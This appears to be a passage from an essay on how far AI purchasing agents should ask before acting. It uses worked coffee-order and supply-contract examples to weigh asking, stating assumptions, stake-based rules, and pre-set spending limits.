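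Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to describe the problems AI agents raise, including how much discretion they have and how little their users know about what they do. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A human buyer knows that a bad guess may lose them the client or the job. An AI agent isn't under that pressure, so there is more reason to prevent bad guesses beforehand, by having the agent ask first or by limiting what it can do.

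### A bag of coffee and a year's contract

How often an agent should ask is still disputed. Two orders with different stakes make the arguments easier to judge. In the original coffee order, offer A costs $20 for one month's supply and offer C costs $48 for three. In the second order, a company with several offices drinks 50 kg of coffee a month and tells its agent to "find us a cheap supplier for the year." Suppose two contracts are available. The fixed one delivers 50 kg every month at $12 a kilogram, and the company can't cancel it. The flexible one charges $14 a kilogram for whatever the company orders.

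| Cost over the year | Fixed contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| The company drinks 50 kg a month throughout | **$7,200** | $8,400 |
| It closes offices after three months and then drinks 20 kg a month | $7,200 | **$4,620** |

The fixed contract costs $1,200 less if nothing changes and $2,580 more if the offices close. "Cheap" could mean the lowest price at today's consumption or the smallest commitment, and nothing in the offers shows which matters more.

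### Ask whenever the readings lead to different orders

One argument for asking is that the money belongs to the company, so someone there should make any choice that makes a material difference. This policy is also easier for the agent to follow than the cost rule. The agent has to work out what it would buy under each reading and compare the results, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely its guess is to be right, which models don't always do well.

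This policy is clearly right for the contract. If the agent would otherwise sign the fixed contract, even a 1% chance of closures means an expected loss of about $26, so a $5 question is worth asking. The agent should ask whether consumption might fall this year, since "what do you mean by cheap?" would probably not reveal the closures.

The two readings of the coffee instruction also lead to different orders, so the agent would ask, though much less depends on the answer. People who object to constant interruptions have a reasonable point here. Questions take time, and OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that making users confirm trivial actions could also teach them to confirm everything automatically. An agent that asks about every bag of coffee may then get a careless yes when it asks about the contract.

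Defenders of asking can answer that a standing instruction needs only one question, however often the agent carries it out, and that an agent can save its small questions for a single message. This solves most of the problem for one agent, but it helps less when a manager has 30 loose instructions outstanding and each justifies its own question. The agent also still has to judge the stakes, because the policy depends on whether a difference of a few dollars is "material".

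### Act on the likeliest reading and state it

People often find it easier to judge a specific purchase than to define a word. A manager who has never thought about what "cheap" means can look at "$48 for three months' coffee" and know at once whether that is acceptable. Meanwhile, the agent has restocked the coffee, and if it usually guesses right, the manager rarely has to do anything. The House of Lords also thought it fair to let an agent act on a reasonable reading of the instructions.

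For the coffee, the agent would order C and begin its confirmation by stating its assumption that the manager wants the lowest cost over three months. For the contract, stating the assumption after signing would be useless, because the company couldn't cancel. The agent could instead prepare the fixed contract, leave it unsigned, and add one sentence: "This is cheapest if you keep drinking 50 kg a month, but it would cost $2,580 more if you closed offices in the spring." It would then be asking for approval, but with a much better question than it could have asked at the start.

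Busy people don't read confirmations, so an agent may get no reply. The law can treat silence as agreement, as in the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906). The agents' document of authority could reasonably be read as letting them make provisional contracts that would bind the principals unless they objected. If the agents acted on that reading and the principals didn't object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the principals had agreed. An AI purchasing agent could work similarly by announcing an order in the morning and placing it at 4 p.m. unless the manager objects.

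A manager's silence is a reasonable basis for deciding who pays, but it is poor evidence of what the manager wants, because the manager may just be on vacation. It is better for the agent to make the smaller commitment when it gets no reply. If the manager doesn't answer by 4 p.m., the agent buys the 1 kg bag, and it buys 3 kg only if told to. Likewise, the contract would stay unsigned without a reply. This doesn't help when the agent doesn't realize it is making an assumption.

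### Let the stakes decide

Under a third policy, the agent guesses when a mistake would be small or easy to undo, and asks otherwise. This is the cost rule in a form people can use without probabilities, and it is the closest thing to common ground in the developers' documents. It balances the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question, while the first two policies each focus on one of these.

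It also encourages the agent to look for a smaller step. The 1 kg bag costs $20 and offer C costs $16 a kilogram, so if the manager would have preferred C, the agent has wasted only $4 and can raise the matter before next month's order. The fixed contract has no smaller step, so the agent should ask first.

OpenAI also preferred actions that the agent can reverse by itself to those that leave work for the user. If the supplier will take back an order but the manager has to repack the coffee and wait for a courier, the order is only partly reversible.

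Agents may be bad at judging stakes. The agents Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more cautious with live systems. A company can take this judgment away from the model, for example by setting a spending limit in its payment system. The agent then has to ask before exceeding it, however confident it is.

A spending limit should apply to the whole commitment. A cap of $1,000 a month would allow the fixed contract, because each payment is only $600, although signing commits the company to $7,200. Small orders can also add up without exceeding the cap. An agent that bought offer B every month would spend $65 at a time and $780 over the year, while four orders of C would supply the same office for $192. No single order seems large enough to ask about, so somebody also has to review the total from time to time.

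### Write the measure and the limits down first

The last policy is to set the criterion before the agent starts. That way, the same criterion applies to every order, even if the model changes, and ordinary software can enforce part of it. Because the limit is written down, an auditor can later check orders against it without having to guess what the manager had in mind.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec made a version of this a root-level rule. Before an agent acted with any autonomy, it and the user needed a shared understanding of which sub-goals it could pursue, what it could spend or access, and when it had to stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording this in a form that software could check, with fields for the maximum cost, the latest time and the permitted tools, and required a time limit after which the agent would stop. For the two orders, a record might look like this:

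| | Coffee order | Year-long contract |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cost per kilogram drunk, with delivery | Total cost for the year, at 50 kg a month and again with a fall to 20 kg |
| Limits | At most $60 and three months' supply per order | No commitment beyond six months without approval |
| Ask if | No offer fits, or the office's consumption changes | The two totals favor different contracts |

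The coffee limits rule out offer B on both price and quantity. The contract limit stops the agent from signing the fixed contract even if it doesn't account for closures.

But many people can't write such a record. The manager may never have compared cost per kilogram drunk with cost per kilogram bought, and nobody foresees everything that could happen in a year. The usual reply is that the agent should write the first draft, so that the person only has to correct it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and gives the dates, the neighborhood and the account to charge. The agent replies with a short plan that fills in what the user left out, including a $4,000 budget, non-stop flights and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, and asks for corrections before it books anything.

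People may also find limits easier to state than measures. A manager who can't say how much taste is worth may be sure that no order should exceed $60. But a tidy draft of prices and quantities could easily leave out taste, and the manager might not notice.

Sometimes the manager can't answer because the company hasn't decided whether to close the offices. Asking a question or writing a definition won't help then, but the agent can look for terms that suit both outcomes. Suppose the supplier offers a fixed contract at $12.50 a kilogram that the company can leave after six months. If nothing changes, this contract costs $7,500, which is $300 more than the best option. If the offices close, the company pays $3,750 for the first six months and $1,680 for six months on the flexible contract. The total is $5,430, which is $810 more than the best option. The new contract is therefore at most $810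 worse than the best option, compared with $2,580 for the original fixed contract and $1,200 for the flexible one.
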